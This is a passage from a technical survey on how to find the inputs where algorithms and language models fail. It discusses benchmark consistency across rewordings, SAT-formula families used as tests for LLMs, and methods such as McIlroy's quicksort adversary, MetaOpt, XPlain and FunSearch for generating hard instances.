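Astra's result is closest to the model that always fails on a few unrelated prompts. But a family in which all four prompts go wrong 29 percent of the time would also produce 4.6 errors on average, and the strict score cannot distinguish the two. The lenient score helps somewhat. Astra and the rest of the top five reached 100 percent on it, so none of them always failed on any family. Astra is still much less reliable than usual on some questions.

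A failure region also needs a description, which the types of error can help provide. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 percent of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23 percent. Since 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, one would expect 58 percent of the errors to involve images if these prompts were no harder than the others. Instead, a prompt with an image produced at least about twice as many errors as a text-only one. More reasoning time helped the models far less with visual tasks than with text.

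"Counting objects in pictures" is too broad to be a failure region for the best models, although a tester can see from a prompt whether it requires such counting. If 73 percent of Astra's own errors were visual, it would still get only about 2.8 percent of the image prompts wrong. Any region where it fails most of the time must be much narrower, such as pictures in which some objects overlap in a particular way.

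Seed selection may also have biased the ranking of the models. Faisal reports strict family scores of 80.5 percent for Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Of the five older models that Kelly and colleagues used to select the seeds, two were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this selection would have put Google's and Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The effect may be small, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

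People also made mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, according to Faisal, but the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the top models' 96 to 98 percent on the full set. They attempted each question only once, so their consistency over 16 attempts is unknown.

### One wording per question

The prompts in a family differ in content as well as wording, so one may be harder than another. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*. They define a question's *accessibility*, A, as the probability that a model correctly answers a randomly chosen wording of it that keeps its meaning. They estimate A as the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. The estimates for all the questions in a benchmark form the model's *accessibility profile*.

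Two numbers summarise how a model would do with k different wordings of each question:

Access@k = the average over questions of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = the average over questions of A^k

Access@k and Reliable@k are the counterparts of pass@k and pass^k, with new wordings in place of repeated tries. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in any wording and the other half in none, while a second model answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both are right half the time on average. With five wordings per question, the first model scores 50 percent on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while the second scores 97 percent on Access@5 and 3 percent on Reliable@5.

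Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question by, for instance, reordering its clauses, substituting synonyms, or making its tone formal or casual. They discarded versions that shared more than 80 percent of their words with the original. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the meaning was the same, and another model checked whether the original and the reworded version logically implied each other. The researchers kept questions with at least five valid wordings, which left between 106 and 902 questions per benchmark, typically with seven to ten wordings each. Between 18 and 21 models answered all of them.

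The table gives the result for the median model in each column.

| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
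| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

On 11.3 percent of MMLU questions, the median model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most other wordings. The benchmark therefore counts some questions the model usually fails as successes, and some it usually answers correctly as failures.

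These figures are meaningful only if the rewritten questions keep the same meaning. Five people checked 1,072 pairs of wordings from three of the benchmarks and agreed with the automatic checks on 96.9 to 98.0 percent of them. Still, a single faulty rewording can keep a question out of the "right in every wording" column. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic checks on 2.3 percent of pairs. If such cases are spread at random, about 13 percent of questions with six rewordings have at least one that a person would reject. Faulty rewordings could explain part of the 20-point gap between the last two columns for GSM8K, but a much smaller share of the gap for TruthfulQA, which is almost three times as large. They also affect comparisons between models less, because every model answered the same wordings.

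Random variation in the models' answers could be another explanation. To test this, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question on three benchmarks and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2 percent across wordings and 6.6 percent within one wording. Using five wordings instead of five tries at one wording lowered the share of questions with five correct answers by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points and raised the share with at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points. So pass^k on a fixed wording tends to overestimate how reliable a model will be for people who phrase their questions differently.

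The profiles can also change which model looks better. In 53 percent of the 118 model pairs whose average accessibility differed by at most two points, the model that was ahead on Access@5 was behind on Reliable@5. Most of these reversals were small, and only 8 pairs had statistically significant gaps of more than two points in both directions. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Meta's LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of LLaMA-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5, although their averages were almost equal.

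A change that improves a model's accuracy can make the model less consistent. When Faghih and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points. Across six sizes of Qwen3, reasoning lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 3.0 points and the share answered correctly in every wording by 10.9. On GSM8K, reasoning improved both.

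The models in these experiments were small or fairly old by late 2026, so the effects may differ in size in the strongest current models. A language model also wrote the rewordings, and real users may phrase things in ways that model didn't produce. The method can use the same number of answers as an ordinary benchmark run by testing two wordings of half the questions. On five of the six benchmarks, it estimated average accessibility about as precisely as a test of the same questions in one wording estimated accuracy.

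A profile shows how many wordings a model fails on, but not what those wordings have in common. If a tester knew that a model failed mainly on casual wordings, for example, they could predict failures on other casually worded questions and test for them.

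## Whether formulas that are hard for solvers are hard for language models

Research on SAT solvers has produced checkable descriptions of formulas that solvers handle badly. If language models failed on the same formulas, testers could reuse those descriptions instead of searching for new ones. But a model that answers without calling a solver reads the formula as text and writes its answer token by token, so quite different formulas may be hard for it.

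### Accuracy near the random threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables. The main version presented each formula as a menu puzzle. Each clause became one person's preferences, such as liking nachos and ratatouille and disliking pie. The model had to choose dishes that met at least one preference per person, or report that no such menu exists.

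GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had high accuracy on formulas with low or high clause density, but their accuracy dropped to about 10 percent near the threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable, where solvers are also slowest. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did better near the threshold than the other models did on easy formulas.

The similarity to the solver curve suggests a shared source of difficulty, but several other things change with density in random formulas. Ten variables allow 1,024 assignments. With 20 clauses, about 71 assignments satisfy the formula on average, so a random guess works 7 percent of the time. With 43 clauses, about three do, and a guess works 0.3 percent of the time. A model that mostly guessed would therefore do worse near the threshold, even if it never searched. Well above the threshold, it could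 do well again by treating a long list of clauses as a sign that no solution exists.

Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may use this second shortcut. They also found that models generally did better on satisfiable formulas when a larger share of assignments worked. R1 was the exception. Its written reasoning resembled a solver's search, with guesses, forced values and backtracking, but it sometimes overlooked a clause, or stopped before finishing the search and reported that there was no solution, which a correct solver never does.

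The dip near the threshold does not appear in every experiment. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on 320 random 75-variable formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time. Their accuracy was close to 100 percent at density 3.5, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable, and fell towards zero at densities of 5.0 and above, where nearly none are. GPT-5 and o1, two OpenAI reasoning models, were substantially more accurate than the rest at high densities.

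Such a test has *label imbalance*. One answer is correct for most of its questions, so accuracy depends heavily on how often a model gives that answer.

### Matched pairs

To remove the imbalance, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one, made from it by changing one literal or deleting one clause. A model scored on a pair only if it judged both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50 percent accuracy but a pair score of zero, and tossing a coin gives a pair score of 25 percent.

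The satisfiable formulas in these pairs are also unusually constrained. Suppose the two formulas differ only in clause C. Any assignment that satisfies the edited formula must make C false, since otherwise it would also satisfy the original, which is unsatisfiable. So if C has three literals, each of its three variables has the same value in every solution, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

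Each size had 70 pairs. With 25 variables, GPT-5 got both verdicts right for 79 percent of pairs. Models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20 percent, even though their ordinary accuracy was around 50 percent. With 50 variables, GPT-5's score fell to 35 percent, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time, so that figure may not represent the whole set.

A pair score cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because both answers must be right, and a lower score need not indicate bias. On a set of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77 percent and a pair score of 60 percent. Independent answers with that accuracy would both be right 59 percent of the time, so the gap alone does not show bias, though Zhang and colleagues take it as further evidence that ordinary accuracy overstates reasoning ability. A pair score below 20 percent with 50 percent accuracy is stronger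 evidence of bias, because independent answers would give about 25 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also translated the formulas into *vertex cover* problems, which ask whether some set of k points in a network touches every link. The translation preserves the correct answer, but GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables fell from 79 percent to about 27 percent. Length may explain part of the drop, since the standard translation uses two points per variable and three per clause, and would turn 25 variables and 90 clauses into 320 points.

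Matched pairs keep a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but they do not show whether solver difficulty matters. Testing that requires comparing formulas with the same label and similar density but very different proof lengths.

### Parity formulas on two kinds of graph

*Tseitin formulas*, which G. S. Tseitin introduced in 1968, make such a comparison possible. Each one starts from a graph in which every edge is a variable and every vertex has a *charge* of 0 or 1. The clauses require the number of true edges at a vertex to be odd if its charge is 1 and even if its charge is 0.

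Take a triangle with corners A, B and C. Let x be the edge from A to B, y the edge from B to C, and z the edge from C to A. Give A charge 1 and the others charge 0. The clauses are:

- at A, exactly one of x and z is true: (x or z), (not x or not z)
- at B, x and y are equal: (x or not y), (not x or y)
- at C, y and z are equal: (y or not z), (not y or z)

B and C require all three edges to have the same value, but A requires x and z to differ, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The same is true for any graph whose charges add up to an odd number. Every edge has two ends, so adding up the number of true edges at each vertex counts every true edge twice, and the total must be even.

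This argument works for every graph, but the length of a resolution proof depends on the graph's shape. A *ladder* has two rails joined by rungs. Suppose a solver combines the constraints at the vertices on the first ten rungs. Every edge between two of those vertices appears twice and cancels, leaving only the two rail edges that lead to the eleventh rung. The combined constraint either requires these two edges to be equal or requires them to differ, and it can be written in two clauses. The same is true after any number of rungs, so the proof is short.

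In an *expander*, every set of up to half the vertices has many edges leading out of it. Combining the constraints at a group of vertices leaves a parity condition on the edges leading out of the group. If ten edges lead out, expressing that condition takes 2^9 = 512 clauses of ten literals each. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that Tseitin formulas on expanders need exponentially long resolution proofs. Solvers with Gaussian elimination avoid these long proofs by adding up all the constraints, as in the argument about edge ends.

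### Comparing the two on language models

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) used unsatisfiable Tseitin formulas on ladders and on random graphs with three edges at every vertex, which are almost always expanders. With 40 vertices, the expander formula has 60 variables and 160 clauses, or 2.67 clauses per variable. The ladder's four corners have only two edges each, so its formula has 58 variables and 152 clauses, or 2.62 clauses per variable.

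Verma first counted the conflicts that Glucose, a CDCL solver, ran into. The expander formulas caused 3.3 times as many on average at about 12 variables and 51 times as many at about 60. Five other solvers also had far more trouble with the larger expander formulas.

Verma then gave three models the same 243 formulas, each with 12 to 30 variables and written as a plain list of clauses, and asked only for a verdict. If difficulty for solvers carried over to the models, they should have done better on ladders than on expanders. The table shows how often each model was right, counting a missing verdict as wrong. Verma calculated the gaps before rounding.

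| Formulas | Median solver conflicts, about 24 variables | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Dense random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Tseitin on ladders | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Tseitin on expanders | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Gap, ladders minus expanders | | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |

The average gap was +1.7 points, well within chance, but some models had large gaps in opposite directions. The gaps for the two Llama models were statistically significant, and Mistral's narrowly missed significance. The dense random formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for the solver, yet Llama 4 got all 60 of them wrong. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, models were slightly more likely to be right when the solver had more conflicts (a correlation of +0.15).

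These results contradict the prediction that models do worse where solvers do worse, but they are weaker evidence about models that actually work out the answer. Every Tseitin formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is the rate at which it answered "unsatisfiable". Random guessing would score 50 percent on average, and only one of the six Tseitin results is higher. The gaps may therefore reflect which lists of clauses prompt each model to answer "unsatisfiable", rather than how hard the formulas were for the model.

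The 51-fold difference in conflicts applies to larger formulas than the models saw. Their formulas had 12 to 24 variables, and at that size the difference was about 3.5-fold, which may be too small to have a visible effect. Verma could not use larger formulas because the models' accuracy on them is too low to show differences. None of the three models was at the frontier in 2026, and a fourth, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 78 percent of the formulas.

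Verma also tested whether a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, uses more tokens on formulas that are harder for solvers. Among answers that stayed under the limit of 16,384 tokens, the median was 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders. On larger formulas with twice the token limit, the median was higher on expanders, but the difference was within chance. On the dense random formulas, all 28 answers that gave a verdict reached the limit, and almost none were correct.

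In *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) found large differences in difficulty between Tseitin families with similar numbers of clauses. Verma notes that the families also differed in number of variables, input length and clause length. The result shows that clause count is not enough to predict difficulty, but it does not identify proof length as the cause.

### Renaming the variables

Verma's pigeonhole formulas are a cleaner test of the effect of presentation. For each of five sizes, Verma made 15 new versions of the standard formula by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. Renaming turns any resolution proof into another of the same length, so the shortest proof is equally long in every version.

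Llama 3.3 gave the right verdict on all five standard formulas but on only 5 of the 75 new versions, an average drop of 93 percentage points. Llama 4 was wrong on all five standard formulas, so its accuracy could not fall, and its change of only 7 points does not show that renaming leaves it unaffected.

Llama 3.3 may have recognised the standard pigeonhole formula from its training data. To test this, Verma built satisfiable formulas that look like pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19 percent of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2 percent of random satisfiable formulas with the same density and number of variables. So the resemblance had some effect on its answers, but probably not enough to explain its perfect score on the standard versions.

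Llama 3.3's failure region is closer to "pigeonhole formulas with unusual numbering" than to "pigeonhole formulas" in general. A benchmark that used only the standard numbering would miss all of the failures. However, the experiment used only five base formulas, which is too few to show how common this sensitivity to numbering is.

### Failures on formulas that are easy to solve

In a *2-SAT* formula, each clause has at most two literals. A simple algorithm solves these formulas in time proportional to their length. It reads (a or b) as two implications: if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true. Drawing each implication as an arrow gives the *implication graph*. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable x has a path of arrows from x to not x and another path back. For example, take these four clauses:

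(not x or y), (not y or not x), (x or z), (not z or x)

They give the paths x → y → not x and not x → z → x, so x can be neither true nor false.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) generated 2-SAT formulas with different implication graphs and turned them into short statements about, for example, which people are on the blue or red team. When a model answered "satisfiable", they also checked whether its assignment satisfied the formula. In slides for a July 2026 conference, Es-sebbani and colleagues explain that they chose 2-SAT so that nobody could blame a model's failures on the problem's computational difficulty.

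They used four main families. One contains a cycle of implications like the example, and the other three are satisfiable:

- In the equivalence family, each variable outside a freely chosen set must equal one in the set or be its opposite.
- In the backbone family, pairs of clauses such as (x or a) and (x or not a) fix the values of some variables, and the rest can all take the same value.
- In the bridge family, one group of clauses favours true values, another favours false values, and a single clause connects the two groups.

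The table shows results for formulas with about 50 clauses. Each figure comes from ten formulas in six wordings.

| Family | Measure | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory cycle | Right verdict | 12% | 82% | 57% |
| Equivalence | Right verdict | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Equivalence | Valid assignment | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Backbone | Valid assignment | 72% | 77% | 98% |
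| Bridge | Valid assignment | 13% | 62% | 83% |

At roughly the same number of clauses, GPT-OSS 120B produced a valid assignment for 98 percent of backbone formulas but 8 percent of equivalence formulas. The two families also differ in their number of variables, so clause count is not the only relevant measure of size. GPT-OSS 120B correctly answered "satisfiable" for every equivalence formula but rarely supplied a solution, so verdicts alone can be misleading.

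Accuracy also depended on the structure of the implication graph within a family. In the equivalence family at 20 clauses, accuracy dropped when a larger share of the variables were free, which left fewer values for the model to derive from each choice. For cycles at 75 clauses, models did worst when the paths from x to not x and back were about equally long, but this effect was not consistent at other sizes. Es-sebbani and colleagues had expected uneven paths to be harder.

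Some changes that leave the logic alone also affected accuracy. Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy in every family and raised it in the equivalence family, perhaps because groups of related clauses had led models to settle on a wrong pattern too early. Adding filler clauses about unrelated variables lowered accuracy in all three satisfiable families. At a fixed total of 50 clauses, however, 20 equivalence clauses with 30 filler clauses could be easier than 50 equivalence clauses. The difficulty a clause adds therefore depends on its role in the formula.

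Results were similar across six fixed ways of wording the clauses, but accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as part of a spy, heist or detective story. An automatic check recovered the original clause from the model's first attempt 95 percent of the time, and the researchers regenerated or replaced the texts that failed. The rewriting is therefore unlikely to have lost enough information to explain most of the drop.

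### Proofs instead of verdicts

Asking for a proof rules out lucky guesses on unsatisfiable formulas. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on several proof tasks. One task had 300 problems, most of them derived from unsatisfiable formulas, in which models had to prove a conclusion from given premises. Each step could use at most five earlier statements, and a SAT solver checked whether the new statement followed from them.

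The problems were small. Over 95 percent had at most 100 clauses, and an automated prover had found a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps for each. After automatic repair of minor syntax errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72 percent of them, GPT-5.2 53 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 44 percent.

Most of the leading models did very well on *pebbling* problems, in which some tasks depend on others and the goal is to show that the last one can be completed. In the pyramid version, there are two ways to do each task, and checking every combination takes exponentially many steps. A model can avoid this by proving that one level of tasks can be completed, then using that result to prove the next. Leading models also did fairly well on problems about colouring a graph with three colours.

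They did much worse on Tseitin formulas, on a variant of the pigeonhole formula, and on *subset-cardinality* formulas, which include Van Gelder and Spence's block-design formulas. Every model solved fewer than 40 percent of the subset-cardinality problems. Size does not explain the gap, since problems in some of the easier families tended to be larger.

In proof writing, unlike in Verma's verdicts, the families that are hard for resolution were also among the hardest for models. Proof length is still an unlikely cause. These problems all had short resolution proofs, and the proof language allows any logical formula as a step, so the lower bounds for resolution do not apply to it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that both solvers and models struggle to combine many small constraints into one count or parity condition. That is plausible, but their families also differ in many other ways. Verma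 controlled the formulas better, while Arkoudas and Batzoglou used stronger models and a better measure of success. Asking strong models to prove matched ladder and expander formulas unsatisfiable would combine these advantages.

Models can also use knowledge that isn't built into a solver. In more than a dozen of the 70 colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the formulas described a graph. In one, it built its proof around four nodes that were all connected to each other and so could not be coloured with only three colours.

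Some of the models' errors had little to do with the difficulty of the step. In one proof, GPT-5.2 concluded A15 from "A16 or A15", but it correctly rejected this step when asked about it separately. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each of the nine best models' 928 faulty proofs and asked the model that wrote the step whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected every step. This check has its own label imbalance, because a model that always answered "no" would also have scored 100 percent. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave correct counterexamples, which suggests that they could apply the rule to a single step but failed to apply it during a long proof.

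### What carries over from solvers

Size is a useful guide to how hard formulas are for models only when the formulas are built alike. On the contradictory cycles, GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy fell from 92 percent at 5 clauses to 40 percent at 100. But across different families, its results varied widely even at 50 clauses. The Agile and industrial formulas showed the same pattern for solvers. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a set of logic puzzles made from SAT formulas, controls difficulty through the number of clauses. That is reasonable within one kind of formula, but two puzzles with the same number of clauses can differ greatly in difficulty.

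Solvers and language models have trouble with only some of the same structures. Counting and parity are difficult for both resolution-based solvers and models that write proofs. But unusual numbering, clause order, unrelated filler and story-like wording can change a model's answers without changing the length of the shortest resolution proof. A formula family that defeats solvers is therefore worth including in a test of language models, but the test should also vary how the formulas are presented. Passing it would not show that the model handles easier formulas reliably.

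The newest models in these experiments were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, so the accuracy figures probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Access to a solver would change the results more fundamentally, because a model given a plain list of clauses could pass it to the solver and report the answer. The model would then fail mainly where the solver ran out of time, so solver difficulty would again be a good predictor of its failures.

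If the problem were stated as a story or a scheduling request, the model would first have to translate it into clauses. Zhang and colleagues, who propose combining models with solvers but did not test the idea, point out that such translations are prone to subtle errors. A solver cannot correct these errors, because it would correctly solve the mistranslated formula. Testers would then have to look for two kinds of failure region: formulas the solver cannot finish and descriptions the model mistranslates.

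## Generating inputs on which an algorithm does badly

Testers who can run an algorithm as often as they like need not wait for a random sample to land in a failure region. They can search for bad inputs directly. For an algorithm H that tries to keep some cost low, the task is to find a valid instance I that maximises

R(I) = cost of H's solution to I / cost of the best solution to I

A ratio of 1 means that H did as well as possible. The cost might be the number of bins a packing program fills or the number of comparisons a sorting program makes. The formula does not weight instances by how often they occur, so a bad instance counts in full even if it is rare in use.

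The theorem that every efficient SAT algorithm has its own hard distribution comes with a search procedure, but it is far too slow to run. Until recently, people mostly built bad instances by hand. *U-Examples* (Hosseini, 2026) surveys seventy years of such constructions in optimisation and finds no general recipe. Each one exploits a particular method's rule for choosing its next step. Klee and Minty's example, for instance, exploits the simplex method's pivot rule.

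### An adversary for quicksort

Some algorithms reveal their weak points as they run. The standard sorting routine in C determines which of two items is smaller only by calling a comparison function supplied by the user. *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes a comparison function that sets the order of the items during the sort, while keeping its answers consistent.

Quicksort splits the list by comparing every other item with one item, the *pivot*, and is slow when nearly everything ends up on one side. McIlroy's function starts by treating every item as "gas", whose value is undecided but will be larger than any value already fixed. When quicksort compares two gas items, the function fixes one of them, preferring the one that is probably the pivot. It fixes the pivot by the second such comparison at the latest, while almost every other item is still gas and will therefore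 be larger than the pivot. Each round thus leaves all but a few items still to be sorted. The fixed values end up as an ordinary list of numbers, which will be just as slow to sort again if the program makes the same pivot choices.

The routine in Digital Unix needed n²/4 comparisons against this adversary. For 10,000 items that is 25 million, about 160 times as many as a simple quicksort needs on a typical shuffled list. Using the median of three items as the pivot, a common precaution, did not help. Finding the median fixes the values of two of the three items, and each round removes only two items from the list left to sort.

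The operating system OpenBSD keeps McIlroy's program among its tests. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c* lists the comparisons that several methods need for 4,096 items:

| Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort, which switches to heapsort when quicksort goes badly | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

Random pivots fail here because the adversary answers after the program has chosen its pivot. They do protect against a list that someone wrote in advance. On any fixed list of 4,096 different numbers, quicksort with random pivots needs about 56,500 comparisons on average.

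McIlroy's method needs no source code and no trial and error, but it works only because he knew how quicksort operates. Against insertion sort, the same adversary forced only n − 1 comparisons, the fewest possible.

### Describing the algorithm to an optimiser

*Local search* doesn't need such knowledge. It starts with a list of numbers, changes them slightly at random, and keeps changes that raise R. It works on any program that runs, but it can get stuck at an instance where no small change raises R.

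*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) instead gave an optimisation program a mathematical description of the algorithm. Its tool, MetaOpt, analyses *heuristics*, which are fast methods that do not always find the best solution. Microsoft uses one of these, demand pinning, to route traffic through its wide-area network. Demand pinning sends every demand at or below a threshold along the shortest path, then routes the larger demands as well as possible with the remaining capacity.

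Suppose the links from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3 can each carry 100 units, and a detour from 1 to 3 through nodes 4 and 5 can carry 50. The demands are 50 units from 1 to 3, 100 from 1 to 2, and 100 from 2 to 3. With a threshold of 50, demand pinning sends the small demand through node 2, which uses half the capacity of each main link. Only 50 units of each large demand then fit, so the network carries 150 units. Sending the small demand by the detour would let the network carry all 250.

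MetaOpt searches for such demands by solving

maximise H′(I) − H(I) over all allowed inputs I

where H′(I) is the traffic that the best routing carries and H(I) is the traffic that the heuristic carries. The difficulty is that H(I) is itself the result of an optimisation. If the solver knew only the capacity limits, it could make H(I) small by leaving links empty, which demand pinning would never do. MetaOpt therefore replaces the heuristic's optimisation with a set of conditions that only its best solutions satisfy. H′ needs no such treatment, because the solver is already trying to make it as large as possible.

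On a network with 197 nodes, MetaOpt found demands for which the shortfall was 33.9 percent of the total link capacity. When Namyar and colleagues allowed only sparse demands with the large ones between nearby nodes, as in real traffic, the shortfall was still 33.4 percent. On two routing heuristics, MetaOpt found shortfalls 1.7 to 17 times as large as the largest found by random search or either of two kinds of local search. For a bin-packing heuristic, it rediscovered an example that had taken theorists decades to find, in which the heuristic uses eight bins when six are enough.

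The bad inputs also helped to repair the heuristic. They contained many small demands between distant nodes, which take up capacity on a long series of links. Pinning small demands only when the nodes are close together made the gap 12.5 times smaller. Running demand pinning alongside a different heuristic and keeping the better result narrowed the gap by only 6 percent, because MetaOpt found inputs that were bad for both.

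### From one bad input to a region

An operator can't tell from a single bad input which other inputs to avoid. *First-fit* is a heuristic that puts each arriving item into the first bin with enough room. In MetaOpt's example, four items arrive in order, taking up 1, 49, 51 and 51 percent of a bin. First-fit puts the first two together and each of the others in its own bin, for a total of three. Two bins would have been enough, with 49 and 51 in one and 1 and 51 in the other.

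The exact sizes are unimportant. If the four items have sizes a, b, c and d, in order of arrival, first-fit uses three bins where two would do whenever

- a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + d ≤ 1
- a + b + c, a + b + d and c + d are all greater than 1

Sizes of 30, 40, 60 and 55 percent also satisfy these inequalities. The inequalities define a failure region because anyone can check them without running first-fit.

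Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain*, describe a prototype that looks for such regions automatically:

1. MetaOpt finds one bad input.
2. XPlain samples inputs around it and extends the sampled area in directions where bad inputs are common.
3. A decision tree fitted to these samples gives the region more exact boundaries.
4. A statistical test checks whether the heuristic does worse inside the region than just outside it.
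5. XPlain excludes the region and starts again, until MetaOpt finds no more inputs with a large gap.

XPlain also compares the heuristic's decisions with the optimal ones on thousands of inputs from a region. For demand pinning, the comparison showed that the small demands all shared one shortest path, which the optimal routing avoided.

The regions passed the statistical test easily, with a p-value of 2 × 10^−60 for demand pinning. But with enough samples, even a small difference between inputs inside and outside a region would pass, so the p-value does not show that the algorithm does badly on most inputs in the region. The tree can describe a region only in terms of the features it is given. Raw input values worked for small examples, but someone would have to design features for larger ones.

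### Programs that write instances

A third method searches programs that output instances, rather than the instances themselves. In *FunSearch*, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model receives an earlier program and writes a variation on it. The system runs the new program, scores its output, and stores both in a database from which it picks the next program to vary.

Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, used FunSearch on four problems and then improved its best programs by hand:

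- **Knapsack.** Each item has a weight and a profit. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds items one by one and keeps a list of the selections that offer a sensible trade-off between the two. The score is the length of the longest list along the way divided by the length of the final one.
- **Bin packing.** Items arrive in random order, and *Best-Fit* puts each into the fullest bin that has room for it. The score is the average number of bins it uses divided by the smallest possible number.
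- **Clustering.** A hierarchy divides points into ever fewer groups by merging two groups at a time. The score compares the best hierarchy with the best separate grouping at each level and takes the worst level.
- **Gasoline.** Fuel canisters have to go between the stretches of a circular road so that a car can get round with the smallest possible tank. The score is for a heuristic that fixes one position at a time, in a version where each quantity has several components.

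| Problem | Best score known before | Local search, best of 30 runs | FunSearch, best of 30 runs | After human work | Known upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, n items | 2.0 | 1.93 | 646.92 | grows like n^(c√n) | about 2^n |
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Clustering | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 | 16 |
| Gasoline | 2.0 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 | none |

The clustering result is not about a weak algorithm. On those points every hierarchy does badly at some level, whatever method produced it.

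The columns are not directly comparable because each local search ran for three minutes on instances of a fixed size, whereas a program can generate larger ones. The gasoline score of 4.65 comes from a three-component instance with 124 canisters, but local search used two components and 14 canisters. At that smaller size, the final construction scores 2.17, barely more than local search. The large scores in the table therefore depend heavily on the larger instances that programs can generate.

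People turned these finds into theorems. For the knapsack problem, Nikoleit and colleagues removed redundant items from a FunSearch program, replaced others with powers of two, and proved that the ratio grows faster than any fixed power of n. This settled an open question by showing that the algorithm's running time is not always polynomial in the size of its input and output. The gasoline instances disprove a conjecture that the heuristic never does worse than twice the optimum. The researchers found that the scores kept rising at every size they computed, but they have not proved that the rise continues.

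### Six sixths and seven sevenths

FunSearch's best bin-packing program produces seven items of size 0.114, five of size 0.08, one of size 0.2 and one of size 0.6. The researchers noticed the repetition and reduced the program to a single line, which outputs *a* items of size 1/*a* and *b* items of size 1/*b*. With *a* = 6 and *b* = 7, you can work out by hand how Best-Fit packs the items.

The six items of size 1/6 fill one bin exactly and the seven of size 1/7 fill another, so all 13 items fit into two bins with no space left over. No mixture of the two sizes fills a bin exactly, because the only whole-number solutions to x/6 + y/7 = 1 are x = 6, y = 0 and x = 0, y = 7. Any packing that puts both sizes in the same bin therefore wastes space and needs a third bin.

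Any six of the items fit into one bin, so Best-Fit always puts the first six to arrive into the first bin. It uses only two bins if those six are all the same size. There are 1,716 possible orders of the two sizes. The first six items are all sixths in one order and all sevenths in seven orders, since the remaining seventh can come at any of the seven later positions. Best-Fit puts that last seventh into the first bin even if sixths arrive before it, because the first bin is the fullest one with room for it. So Best-Fit succeeds in 8 of the 1,716 orders, or 0.5 percent, and uses 2.995 bins on average, for a score of 1.498.

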